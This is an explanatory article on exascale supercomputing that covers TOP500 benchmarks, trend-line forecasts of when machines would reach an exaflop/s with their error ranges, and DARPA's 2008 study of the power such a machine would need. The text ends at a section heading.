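# Exascale computing targets and extrapolations of TOP500 supercomputer performance

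## Flops, the TOP500 list and the exascale goal

An exascale computer performs at least one exaflop/s, which is 10^18 (a billion billion) floating-point operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. Some planners also required memory and bandwidth to match. In the late 2000s US government planners and forecasters expected the first such machine within about a decade, on a power budget of 20 megawatts. In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass one exaflop/s on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest supercomputers with a known result on a standard test.

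### Operations, prefixes and precision

A computer stores a floating-point number much like scientific notation, as a sign, a string of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. A floating-point operation, or flop, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies that, for the list, the numbers must be 64 bits long. Speed is the number of these operations per second, written flop/s, with a new prefix for every factor of a thousand.

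| Unit | Operations per second | First No. 1 system on the list at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| gigaflop/s | 10^9 | none (supercomputers got there in the 1980s, before the list) |
| teraflop/s | 10^12 | ASCI Red, United States, 1997 |
| petaflop/s | 10^15 | Roadrunner, United States, 2008 |
| exaflop/s | 10^18 | Frontier, United States, 2022 |
| zettaflop/s | 10^21 | none yet |

The step from tera to peta took 11 years and the step from peta to exa took 14.

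The 64-bit format, called FP64 or "double precision", keeps about sixteen decimal digits. Formats of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits keep fewer, but they need smaller circuits and move less data, so the same chip can do many more operations per second. Work on AI models mostly uses these shorter formats. A speed in exaflop/s therefore means little without the format. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) include results from a companion test, HPL-MxP, which lets a machine do most of its work in short formats and then recover full accuracy. Japan's Fugaku reaches 0.442 exaflop/s in FP64 and 2.0 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision test. CHIE-4, which SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 accelerators, reaches 0.135 exaflop/s in FP64 and 3.3 on the mixed-precision test, more than 24 times as much. Neither machine is exascale in the sense that the forecasters meant, though both would be if operations in shorter formats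 counted.

### How HPL turns a run into a speed

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their performance on High-Performance Linpack (HPL). The program generates a dense system of *n* equations in *n* unknowns, with pseudo-random coefficients. "Dense" means that practically every unknown appears in every equation. HPL solves the system by the elimination method taught in school, using one equation to remove one unknown from the remaining equations and repeating until only one unknown is left. It reorders the equations as it goes to keep rounding errors small.

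Nobody counts the operations as they happen. Removing the first unknown means updating roughly *n*^2 entries, at one multiplication and one subtraction each (a subtraction counts as an addition). The next round updates a slightly smaller table, and so on down to nothing. These rounds add up to (2/3)*n*^3 operations, plus a term in *n*^2 that hardly matters when *n* is large. The speed is this number divided by the elapsed time:

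speed ≈ (2/3)*n*^3 / time

IBM's Blue Gene/L led the list in the mid-2000s. For the November 2005 list, it solved a system of 1,769,471 equations at 280.6 teraflop/s. The formula gives 3.7 × 10^18 operations for a system of that size, so the run must have lasted about 3 hours and 40 minutes. A machine sustaining one exaflop/s would do the same arithmetic in under four seconds.

Because the operation count comes from a formula, the rules must prevent anyone from doing less work than the formula assumes. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* bars fast matrix multiplication such as Strassen's method, which needs fewer operations and would make a machine look faster than it is. The rules also exclude solving in lower precision and then refining the answer, and imitating floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. The list therefore records only how fast machines run a fixed procedure, and leaves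 out progress in algorithms.

Sites may choose *n* themselves, and they usually make it large enough to fill most of the memory. The arithmetic grows with *n*^3 but the data only with *n*^2, so a larger problem gives the processors more to do for each number they fetch. This favors machines with fast arithmetic and slow memory. HPCG, another companion test, uses sparse equations, in which most entries are zero and fetching data takes most of the time. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, reaches 2,198 petaflop/s on HPL and 22 on HPCG, or one percent of its HPL speed.

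HPL overstates useful speed but appears to be a better guide to trends. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) compares the No. 1 machine of each November from 1993 to 2014 with that year's winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for real scientific programs. The prize programs ran on average at half the HPL speed of the top machine, and the two series grew at nearly the same rate, by factors of 1.85 and 1.89 a year. Ordinary programs do much worse than these showpieces.

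### Rmax and Rpeak

The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the best speed it has reached on HPL, and it determines the machine's rank. Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of cores by the clock rate and by the number of operations a core can finish in each clock cycle. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores at 1.55 gigahertz, so its listed Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle.

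The gap between Rmax and Rpeak varies by machine. LineShine's Rmax is 80 percent of its Rpeak. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has an Rpeak of 1.980 exaflop/s and an Rmax of 1.012 exaflop/s, or 51 percent. A forecast scored on Rpeak can therefore come true well before the same forecast scored on Rmax. The term "the first exascale machine" usually refers to Rmax.

### Why the list uses one measured test

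The TOP500 grew out of a count of the supercomputers each manufacturer had installed, which Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim published from 1986. The count was useful while "supercomputer" meant a large vector machine (one that applies each instruction to a whole row of numbers) from one of a handful of firms. By the end of the decade there were also small vector machines and machines made of hundreds of ordinary processors, and a count that combined them all was not very informative. Meuer and Erich Strohmaier spent two years trying other measures before settling on a list of fixed length, ranked by performance. The first edition came out in June 1993.

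The list's founders insisted on measured speeds because, as Strohmaier and colleagues recall, vendors' estimates were often outlandish, and some described systems that did not work reliably or did not exist. They also required a single test, since results from different programs are not comparable. They chose Linpack mostly for practical reasons. It had by far the most results available, while the main rival, a set of NASA-derived tests closer to real applications, could have ranked no more than 40 percent of the systems. The founders did not consider Linpack a measure of overall performance. In a chapter of their 1994 report, *The LINPACK Benchmark*, they described the results as a first realistic correction to peak figures that no machine attains.

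TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* also states that the editors may check any submitted result and that they disqualify machines whose main purpose is a high ranking.

The list's biggest weakness as a historical record is that submission is voluntary. The Next Platform (2025) named China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that did not submit. According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), China was known to have several exascale-class systems that it had not entered. Frontier is therefore the first exascale machine on the list, but it may not have been the first one built.

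### No. 1, No. 500 and the sum

Forecasters have drawn trend lines through three different series from the list, and these measure different things.

The speed of the No. 1 system reflects what one highly motivated buyer has paid for and submitted to the list. It rises in jumps, and a single government's budget decision can advance or delay a jump by years. The No. 500 system marks the entry level. Its speed depends on hundreds of ordinary purchases by universities, companies and weather services, so it changes more smoothly and better indicates what a typical large buyer can afford. The sum of all 500 speeds is the total listed capacity, which also evens out single purchases but depends heavily on the top few machines.

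In the first list, the No. 1 system ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s and the No. 500 at 0.4 gigaflop/s. For November 2026, ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives 2.198 exaflop/s for No. 1, 2.857 petaflop/s for No. 500 and 19.57 exaflop/s for the sum. The five exascale machines make up well over a third of that sum. The top ten had not changed since June, but the speed needed to enter the list had risen by 7.3 percent. Because the sum is always larger than the No. 1 speed, it passes any milestone earlier, so a forecast that "the list" will reach an exaflop/s has to specify which of the three figures it means.

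### From megawatts to picojoules

Speed was only half of the exascale goal. The other half was power, for which engineers use two units that are reciprocals of each other. A watt is one joule per second, so 20 megawatts is 2 × 10^7 joules per second. Spread over 10^18 operations per second, that leaves

2 × 10^7 / 10^18 = 2 × 10^-11 joules per operation, or 20 picojoules (pJ) per flop.

A machine that runs at 10^18 flop/s on 20 megawatts delivers 10^18 / (2 × 10^7) = 5 × 10^10 flop/s per watt, or 50 gigaflop/s per watt (GF/W). A more efficient machine has a higher GF/W figure and uses fewer picojoules per flop.

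The 20 pJ must cover the whole machine, including its memory and network. Peter Kogge, the computer architect who led a study of exascale designs for DARPA, the US military's research agency, explained the difficulty in the article *The Tops in Flops* (2011). At the time of the study, the arithmetic circuits alone needed about 70 pJ per operation, which he expected to fall to between 5 and 10 pJ within a decade. But an operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, and moving those nearly 200 bits between chips, boards and racks uses far more energy than the arithmetic.

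### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Strohmaier and colleagues express it as growth by a factor of 1.59 a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The law does not cover how fast the transistors run or how much power they draw.

For decades a second regularity took care of those. Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, is the rule that smaller transistors run faster while a given area of chip draws the same power as before. The reason lies in the voltage. Each time a circuit switches on and off, the supply pushes a charge through it. The charge is proportional to the voltage, and the energy needed to move it is the charge times the voltage, so the energy goes up with the voltage squared. Multiplied by the number of switchings per second,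 this gives

power = capacitance × voltage^2 × clock frequency

where capacitance is the amount of charge the circuit holds per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every length on the chip by 30 percent. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then draws 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half its former power, and twice as many fit in the same space. The chip does more work and gets no hotter.

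This scaling stopped between about 2005 and 2007. Supply voltages had fallen to around one volt, and below that transistors leak too much current when they are supposed to be off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors and raising the clock rate as before leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, so doubling their number doubles the heat. Clock rates levelled off at about 3 gigahertz, a limit that engineers call the power wall. Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them for more cores. The exascale forecasts date from just after this change, when past performance data still reflected the years before it.

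### Three dates

The dates given for exascale come from different kinds of statement, and 2015 came from a question rather than a prediction. In 2007 DARPA asked Kogge's panel what technologies engineers would need to build an exaflop/s machine by 2015, within 20 megawatts and 500 racks. The question was deliberately hard, allowing seven years from the first petaflop/s machine when the previous factor of a thousand had taken 11. The panel's 2008 report concluded that such a machine was out of reach by 2015.

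Extending the TOP500 trend gave a date of about 2018 for exascale performance, and US Department of Energy planning also pointed to that date. Before 2008, performance on the list grew about a thousandfold every 11 years. Adding one more such interval to the petaflop/s reached in 2008 gives 2018 or 2019, depending on the growth rate and the starting month. This date was a forecast that assumed the old rate would continue.

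Frontier entered the TOP500 list in 2022 with an Rmax above one exaflop/s, three or four years after the date extrapolated from the trend. This shows when the exascale speed goal was met in FP64 on the HPL benchmark, among machines whose owners submitted results. DARPA's terms also covered power and floor space, and the date Frontier entered a speed ranking doesn't show whether it met those.

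## Forecasts made by extending the TOP500 trend

The speeds of the No. 1 machines from 1993 to 2008 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending that line puts exascale in 2018 or 2019. This forecast requires only the published lists and does not account for chips, budgets or power supplies.

### From two list entries to a date

If speed grows by the same factor *g* every year, then after *t* years

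speed = starting speed × *g*^*t*

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(speed) = log(starting speed) + *t* × log(*g*)

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log(*g*). In base-10 logarithms, each step from tera to peta to exa is 3 units, and one exaflop/s is at 18.

A Thinking Machines CM-5 at Los Alamos, with 1,024 processors, led the first list in June 1993 at 59.7 gigaflop/s. IBM's Roadrunner, also at Los Alamos, led the June 2008 list at 1.026 petaflop/s. The base-10 logarithms of these speeds in flop/s are 10.776 and 15.011. A straight line through them rises 4.235 in 15 years, or 0.2823 a year, which means that speed grows by a factor of 1.92 a year. One exaflop/s is 2.989 above Roadrunner on this scale, so the line reaches it 10.6 years later, in January 2019. TOP500 (2009) lists an improved speed of 1.105 petaflop/s for Roadrunner in June 2009.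 Using that figure for June 2008 by mistake brings the date forward by only two months.

Most forecasters fit a line to all the points instead of joining the first to the last. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For the June lists from 1993 to 2008, it gives growth by a factor of 1.90 a year and a crossing of one exaflop in August 2019.

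The choice of lists matters more than the method. In the table below, the November speeds up to 2002 come from Strohmaier and colleagues (2015). The last two endpoints come from Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, and Dongarra (2021), in *HPC*.

| First point | Last point | Annual growth factor | Line reaches 1 exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 (59.7 gigaflop/s) | June 2008 (1.026 petaflop/s) | 1.92 | January 2019 |
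| November 1993 (124.5 gigaflop/s) | June 2008 | 1.86 | August 2019 |
| November 1996 (368.2 gigaflop/s) | June 2008 | 1.98 | July 2018 |
| November 2001 (7.226 teraflop/s) | June 2008 | 2.12 | August 2017 |
| November 2002 (35.86 teraflop/s) | June 2008 | 1.82 | November 2019 |
| June 1993 | November 2005 (280.6 teraflop/s) | 1.98 | November 2017 |
| June 1993 | June 2012 (16.32 petaflop/s) | 1.93 | September 2018 |
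| June 1993 | June 2018 (122.3 petaflop/s) | 1.79 | January 2022 |
| June 1993 | June 2021 (442 petaflop/s) | 1.76 | November 2022 |

Between November 2001 and November 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator raised the performance record fivefold. A trend line that starts just before that jump is steep and reaches exascale in 2017, while one that starts just after it reaches exascale in late 2019. With data up to 2012, the projected date stays within about a year of 2018. The same method gave 2022 only after growth at the top of the list had slowed for several years, and by then exascale was less than four years away.

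A line through the average of the list gives a similar growth rate, but the forecast date depends on which speed is extrapolated. The average is the sum divided by 500, so both grow at the same rate. According to TahawulTech (2009), the sum rose from 1.17 teraflop/s in June 1993 to 22.6 petaflop/s in June 2009, a factor of 1.85 a year. At this rate, a No. 1 machine starting from Roadrunner's speed would reach an exaflop/s in August 2019, the sum would reach it in 2015, and the average machine in 2025. The actual sum in June 2018 was 1.21 exaflop/s.

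### Published forecasts and how they fared

In the 1990s, the TOP500's editors began extending the list's trend to forecast performance, and their early results gave them reason for confidence. At a conference in 1997, when Intel's ASCI Red was the only teraflop/s machine on the list, Hans Meuer predicted that every system on the list would reach at least one teraflop/s by 2005. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) quotes his recollection that many in the audience probably thought he was crazy. Every system on the June 2005 list met that threshold.

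In 1999 the editors forecast a 100-teraflop/s machine by 2005 and a petaflop/s machine in about 2009. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) refitted the trend lines with newer lists and again forecast a petaflop/s machine in about 2009. Roadrunner reached that speed a year earlier. The paper also speculated that a machine would exceed 100 petaflop/s around 2015 or shortly after. It assumed that speed doubles every year, although its own fit for the No. 1 position was a factor of about 1.8 a year. Over ten years, doubling multiplies speed by 1,024 and a factor of 1.8 multiplies it by 357, so the rounding nearly tripled the forecast speed.

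Meuer published a forecast for the exaflop/s in early 2008, before Roadrunner had run. HPCwire reports his dates as November 2008 for the first petaflop/s system, June 2016 for a list of only petaflop/s systems, and November 2018 for the first exaflop/s. Oil IT Journal's *TOP500 founder looks back at high performance computing (HPC)*, an abstract of a retrospective by Meuer, gives 2015 for the all-petaflop list and 14 months as the doubling time of the No. 1 speed. Roadrunner was almost exactly ten doublings short of an exaflop/s, so each month added to the doubling time delays the projected exascale date by about ten months. A doubling time of 13 months gives early 2019, and 14 months gives January 2020.

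Later forecasts changed little for several years. In *The Top Trends in High Performance Computing*, Gietl and Meuer (2009) expected 100 petaflop/s most likely in 2016 and exascale systems "hopefully" in 2019. The Dutch press report *Adempauze in supercomputing exaflop op komst* (Computable, May 2010) noted a brief lull in the new list but still expected exaflop systems near the end of the decade. Two years later, in *Supercomputers*, Meuer and Gietl used a least-squares fit to all 39 lists published by then and found that the No. 1 speed doubled every 13.2 months. They expected an exaflop/s by 2019 and had "no doubt" that exascale would come within the decade.

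The projected date for an exaflop/s machine began to slip when growth in the TOP500 list slowed. The combined speed of the 500 machines grew by less than a tenth in the six months to June 2014, from 250 to 274 petaflop/s. Vice reported the slowdown and, based on the TOP500's projection chart, forecast that the No. 1 machine would reach an exaflop/s "by around 2020".

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast date | Date on the list |
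|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | no machine below 1 teraflop/s | 2005 | June 2005 |
| 1999 | first 100 teraflop/s | 2005 | 2005 |
| 1999 and 2005 | first petaflop/s | about 2009 | June 2008 |
| 2005 | first 100 petaflop/s | 2015 or shortly after | June 2018 |
| 2009 | first 100 petaflop/s | 2016 | June 2018 |
| 2008 | no machine below 1 petaflop/s | June 2016 | June 2019 |
| 2008 | first exaflop/s | November 2018 | June 2022 |
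| 2009 and 2012 | first exaflop/s | 2019 | June 2022 |
| 2014 | first exaflop/s | about 2020 | June 2022 |

Every forecast in the table for a date before 2010 came true on time or early, and those for later dates all came true two to four years late. TOP500 (2019) announced the first list made up entirely of petaflop systems three years after Meuer's date. A single late project at the top of the list can't explain that delay, because the speed of the slowest system depends on purchases by hundreds of buyers.

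Forecasters have also extended the same trend line to zettascale. Meuer and Gietl mentioned a zettaflop/s around 2030, though they doubted that silicon technology would reach it. TOP500's *Supercomputing Is Heading Toward an Existential Crisis* reports a later forecast, based on the No. 1 curve, of the first zettascale system in 2035.

### The line in forecasts of brain emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated when hardware would be fast enough to simulate a human brain at several levels of detail. They estimated that simulating the brain's network of spiking neurons would require 10^18 flop/s, which they expected hardware to reach in 2019. Simulating the electrical behavior inside each cell would require 10^22 flop/s, expected in 2033. Adding the chemistry of metabolites would raise the requirement to 10^25 flop/s, expected in 2044.

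These dates imply that performance grows by a factor of 1.93 a year during the first 14 years, for a 10,000-fold gain, and by 1.87 a year during the next 11, for a 1,000-fold gain. The TOP500 grew at this pace before 2008. At the Moore's law rate of 1.59 a year, the 10,000-fold gain would take 20 years instead of 14.

The roadmap's dates are for a supercomputer costing $1 million, which makes them much more ambitious than Meuer's, because the leading machines on the list cost hundreds of times as much. The No. 1 machine in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge, reached 149 petaflop/s, about a seventh of what the spiking-neuron model required. Its 27,648 graphics processors alone would cost $276 million at the street price of $10,000 each that Dongarra gives.

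An emulation would need more than fast enough hardware. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates many possible futures instead of giving a single date per level, and treats computing requirements, funding, scanning technology and neuroscience as uncertain. If emulation is feasible at all, the model gives a significant chance of it before 2064.

### Jumps, causes and what a good fit can hide

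The No. 1 speed is a record, and Meuer and Gietl described its curve as a step function. The Earth Simulator led five lists in a row, from June 2002 to June 2004, with no growth in the top speed. In November 2010 China's Tianhe-1A led with 2.57 petaflop/s, and seven months later, according to R&D World, Japan's K computer took over with 8.16 petaflop/s. Forecasting a date for "the first exaflop/s machine" therefore means predicting when one particular step will occur, while the trend line gives only the average growth rate.

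A line fitted to a series of records also looks better than it is, because the record can't fall while the leading machine stays in service, and almost any series that only rises will lie fairly close to some rising line. The least-squares line through the 16 record speeds from the June lists of 1993 to 2008 accounts for 98 percent of the variation in their logarithms, but this doesn't show how long the trend will last.

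A fitted trend also doesn't identify what produced the growth. In 2005 Strohmaier and colleagues split the growth of the whole list into a 1.29-fold annual increase in the number of processors and a 1.40-fold annual increase in the speed of the average processor, which multiply to about 1.80. Over 11 years, these rates would mean 16 times as many processors, each on average 40 times as fast. Extending the line therefore assumes that buyers will keep paying for, housing and powering ever larger machines. Strohmaier and colleagues stated that their projection assumed current development would continue "for some time to come", and they treated the end of Moore's law as outside its scope.

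Power consumption was an early difficulty. Gietl and Meuer hoped for an exaflop/s system in 2019, but noted in the same article that a straightforward extrapolation put how much power it would use at hundreds of megawatts. Both numbers followed from past trends, but few sites could have supplied that much power.

Wright's law, the main alternative to forecasting from time alone, ties progress to cumulative production, which may be closer to a cause. It says that each doubling of the total number of units made lowers the cost per unit by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the errors of the two kinds of forecast across many technologies. In the vast majority of cases, they erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

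### Attaching a range to the date

None of the published dates above came with a margin of error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a standard way to add one. Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data for 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. From each point in the past, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only six years of data up to that point, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the real costs.

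Their model is a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the quantity in question, here the No. 1 speed. Each year

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + μ + shock

where the drift μ is the average yearly gain and the shock is random, with a standard deviation *K*. The important difference from least squares lies in what happens after a surprise. A least-squares forecast treats a fast or slow year as a temporary departure from a permanent line. In a random walk the surprise is permanent, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

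To estimate μ from *m* yearly changes, one subtracts the first value from the last and divides by *m*. The two-point calculation for Roadrunner did exactly this. The forecast for τ years ahead is the last value plus μτ, and its typical error is

*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ under the root is there because shocks accumulate, and the τ²/*m* because the drift is estimated. The second term grows faster than the first, so it dominates long forecasts made from short records.

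For the June lists from 1993 to 2008, *m* is 15, μ is 0.65 and *K* is 0.60. The jumps make *K* high, but not extraordinarily so. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, and their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.51 for a technology improving this fast.

For June 2022, 14 years after Roadrunner, the central forecast is 9.2 exaflop/s, and the typical error is 0.60 × √(14 + 196/15), or 3.1 in natural logarithms. Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the small sample used to estimate *K*, gives error multipliers of 0.69 for the middle half of outcomes and 1.35 for the middle 80 percent. The middle half runs from 1.05 to about 80 exaflop/s, and Frontier's 1.1 exaflop/s falls just inside it.

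The same formula, solved for the time at which each edge of the range reaches one exaflop/s, gives these dates:

| Method, with June lists from 1993 to 2008 | Range | One exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | middle half | autumn 2016 to May 2022 |
| Random walk | middle 80 percent | early 2015 to early 2027 |
| Random walk | middle 95 percent | late 2013 to 2037 |
| Least-squares line | middle 95 percent | October 2017 to September 2021 |

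A range made by Farmer and Lafond's method would have included 2022, toward the slow end. The year falls outside the 95 percent range of an ordinary least-squares line fitted to the same 16 numbers. The least-squares range is narrow because it assumes that the growth rate never changes and that departures from the line soon disappear. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier work showing that ranges based on a fit's residuals tend to be too narrow.

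The wide range may overstate the uncertainty. On the list, a leap is usually followed by a stall, so yearly changes partly cancel out, and *K* overstates how far the series drifts over a decade. Hard disk drives, which improved nearly as fast, had a *K* of only 0.32. With that value, the middle 80 percent would run from September 2016 to June 2022, with Frontier right at the edge. But in most of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, good years tended to follow good years, and their preferred correction for this would widen the range by about a third at 14 years. They also found some evidence that progress beyond 11 years is a little slower than forecast. They tested the method on costs, so its record may not apply to the speed of the world's fastest computer.

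In 2008, such a range would have reflected the uncertainty fairly, but it would not have been very helpful to someone planning a building. Its practical use is to show that the lists alone were not enough to narrow the date much, since the data were about equally compatible with reaching an exaflop/s in 2016 or in 2022.

Ranges based on judgment can also be wrong. *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, concerns the June 2030 list. When it closed in March 2025, the median of 53 forecasters' predictions was 50 exaflop/s, and the middle half ranged from 20 to 114. LineShine, the No. 1 system on the November 2026 list, runs at 2.198 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews. To reach even 20 exaflop/s by June 2030, the record would have to rise about ninefold in a little over three and a half years,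 or by a factor of 1.85 a year, which is close to its pace before 2008.

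## Design studies: the power an exaflop machine would need

Engineers estimate how much power an exaflop/s machine would need by designing it on paper, since a trend line through past speeds gives only a date for the first such machine. They list its parts, estimate how much energy each part will use per operation in the year the machine is built, and multiply by the number of operations per second. DARPA commissioned the most detailed study of this kind in 2007. The study's best design needed 67 megawatts, more than three times DARPA's limit, and over half of that power went into storing and moving data.

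### The panel and its question

DARPA started the study in the spring of 2007 and hired the Georgia Institute of Technology to manage it. Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame chaired the 22-member panel. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, lists 11 members from universities, six from outside academia and five from government. Intel, IBM, Cray, Hewlett-Packard and Micron each had an engineer on the panel. The panel met about a dozen times in the second half of 2007 and finished its report in September 2008. Richards and Campbell (2010), in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*, reprint the report in full.

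DARPA wanted to know whether mainstream technology would make computers a thousand times more capable by 2015 and, if not, which obstacles researchers should tackle first. The panel measured this gain against the petascale machines it expected in 2010 and applied it at three sizes: an exaflop/s in a data center, a petaflop/s in one or two racks, and a teraflop/s in a few chips drawing a few tens of watts. DARPA limited the data center machine to 500 racks and 20 megawatts, counting only the computing equipment, so each rack would have to deliver 2 petaflop/s within 40 kilowatts. To be generally accepted as exascale, the machine would have to exceed 10^18 operations per second on HPL.

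The panel mostly ignored cost, but later planners included it. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* requires a machine that costs less than $200 million, uses less than 20 megawatts and is delivered in 2018, and it leaves every other feature open.

Kogge wrote in the foreword to the 2008 report that its aim was to assess the state of the art, not to propose a system or a detailed schedule for building one. The panel used hypothetical machines, called strawman designs, as test cases to find out where the power would go.

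### Pricing operations and distances

To forecast the cost of an operation, the panel scaled switching energy by capacitance and by the square of the voltage. It assumed that capacitance shrinks in proportion to the width of the lines on the chip, and started from an arithmetic unit that engineers had already optimized for low power. In the 90-nanometer technology of 2004, at 1.1 volts, this unit needed 100 pJ per operation. For a machine built in 2015, the panel expected 32-nanometer chips and chose to run them at 0.6 volts:

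100 pJ × (32/90) × (0.6/1.1)² = 10.6 pJ

The panel itself chose the low voltage. The semiconductor industry's roadmap, a shared forecast of transistor sizes and voltages, gave 0.9 volts for that generation, and the panel estimated that an operation at that voltage would take 29 pJ. The lower voltage reduced the clock speed from 2.8 to 1.5 gigahertz, so the machine needed almost twice as many arithmetic units.

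Kogge later drew on these figures in *The Tops in Flops*. His 70 pJ for the time of the study corresponds to 72 pJ for 2007 in the panel's table. His forecast of 5 to 10 pJ corresponds to the table's low-voltage figures, which are 10.6 pJ for 32-nanometer chips and 5.1 pJ for the next generation. The article gives the design's voltage as 0.5 volts, but in the report that is the voltage for the next generation.

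At 10.6 pJ per operation, 10^18 operations per second would take 10.6 megawatts. Arithmetic would therefore use about half the power budget, not counting the power needed to store and move data.

Moving a number takes energy in proportion to the distance, plus an extra amount for each chip boundary it crosses. With special low-voltage signals, sending a 64-bit number one millimeter across a chip takes 1.2 pJ, so sending it 9 millimeters takes as much energy as the arithmetic. Ordinary signals would use that much in 1.5 millimeters. Sending the number from one chip to another takes 2 pJ per bit, or 128 pJ.

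Reading a number from a main memory chip took about 60 pJ per bit in 2008. The panel assumed that engineers could redesign these chips to use 3 pJ per bit, or 192 pJ for a 64-bit number. If every operation had to move its two inputs and its result to or from main memory, it would take 192 × 3 = 576 pJ, and the machine would draw 576 megawatts. With 2008 memory chips it would draw 11.5 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations. An exaflop/s on 20 megawatts is possible only if nearly all the data stay within a few millimeters of the arithmetic units.

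Waiting for smaller transistors would save less energy than it used to. In projections Kogge presented in 2009, the energy per switching event had fallen 330-fold by the 90-nanometer generation but would fall only another 15-fold by the mid-2020s, because voltages had almost stopped falling.

### Two designs that continued existing machines

The panel first worked out what would happen if manufacturers kept improving the machines they already sold. Its "heavyweight" design started from Red Storm and the Cray XT series, which used fast commodity processors. The reference system had 155 racks and drew 2.5 megawatts. On a typical board, processors used 56 percent of the power and routers, which pass data between processors, used 33 percent. Memory used only 9 percent, although it made up 86 percent of the silicon.

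To project this design forward, the panel let the number of cores per chip grow with transistor density and held the clock rate roughly flat. It kept memory per unit of speed constant and let the power per rack double every three years.

The panel did not know how quickly the energy needed to move a bit would fall, so it ran the calculation twice. In the optimistic model, this energy falls as fast as speed rises, so the routers never need more power. In the pessimistic model, the energy per bit stays constant. For 2015, the optimistic model gives 1 GF/W and the pessimistic one 0.06 GF/W; the goal was 50 GF/W. In the pessimistic model, efficiency hardly improves between 2009 and 2020, because memory and routers use the power that better processors save.

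Even without a power limit, the design fell short of an exaflop. Under the optimistic model, the panel's largest system, with 600 racks, would reach about 160 petaflop/s in 2020 and draw 155 megawatts.

The "lightweight" design started from IBM's Blue Gene machines, which used simple processors with slow clocks. Such processors give off little heat, so IBM could fit 4,096 cores into a rack of Blue Gene/P, which delivered about 0.35 GF/W. The panel's projection started from Blue Gene/L, so the panel could check the first steps against what was known about its successor, Blue Gene/P, and they agreed well. The projected design still fell short of the necessary efficiency in 2015 by a factor of 10 to 100, and it came near an exaflop/s only after 2020. Kogge's 2009 slides gave the date for both evolutionary designs as "at best 2020ish", with limited memory.

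### A machine from a clean sheet of paper

For the third design, the panel dropped the requirement that the machine resemble existing products. William Dally, then at Stanford, did most of the design work, starting with one arithmetic unit and adding whatever it needed to be useful.

A unit needs registers to hold the numbers it is working on, a supply of instructions, and a small nearby memory called a cache. Reading one instruction takes about 15 pJ, more than the arithmetic itself, so Dally made each instruction control four arithmetic units at once. The energy per operation then came to

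10.6 (arithmetic) + 5.5 (registers) + 3.6 (instructions) + 3.6 (cache) = 23.3 pJ

At this energy per operation, an exaflop/s takes 23 megawatts. That exceeds DARPA's limit, even though the design doesn't yet include main memory, a network or any connection between cores.

The next step was the chip. Dally allowed it 150 watts for active circuits, divided this power among arithmetic, caches and outside connections, and then worked out how many cores it could support. The answer was 742 cores with four arithmetic units each, running at 1.5 gigahertz:

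742 × 4 × 1.5 × 10^9 = 4.45 × 10^12 operations per second

Each processor chip had 16 gigabytes of memory in 16 chips attached directly to it. A rack held 384 of these processor chips with their memory and reached 1.7 petaflop/s. The whole machine needed 583 racks, with 166 million cores, and drew 67.7 megawatts.

| Part of the machine | Share of power | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | 17% | 11.5 |
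| Memory, from registers to disks | 31% | 21 |
| Moving data within and between chips and racks | 27% | 18 |
| Leakage through transistors that are switched off | 25% | 17 |

About two-thirds of the memory power went to the constantly used registers and caches closest to the arithmetic units. But 60 percent of the power for moving data went to links between racks, which took 11 megawatts, nearly as much as all the arithmetic.

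No single use of power accounts for the design exceeding the limit. The machine would still have drawn 56 megawatts if arithmetic had used no power, and about 50 megawatts if there had been no leakage.

On 20 megawatts, the clean-sheet machine would have reached about 300 petaflop/s:

| Design for 2015 | GF/W | Peak speed on 20 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Heavyweight, pessimistic | 0.06 | 1 petaflop/s |
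| Heavyweight, optimistic | 1 | 20 petaflop/s |
| Lightweight | 0.5 to 5 | 10 to 100 petaflop/s |
| Clean sheet | 14.7 | 300 petaflop/s |
| DARPA's goal | 50 | 1,000 petaflop/s |

### Favorable assumptions in the 67 megawatts

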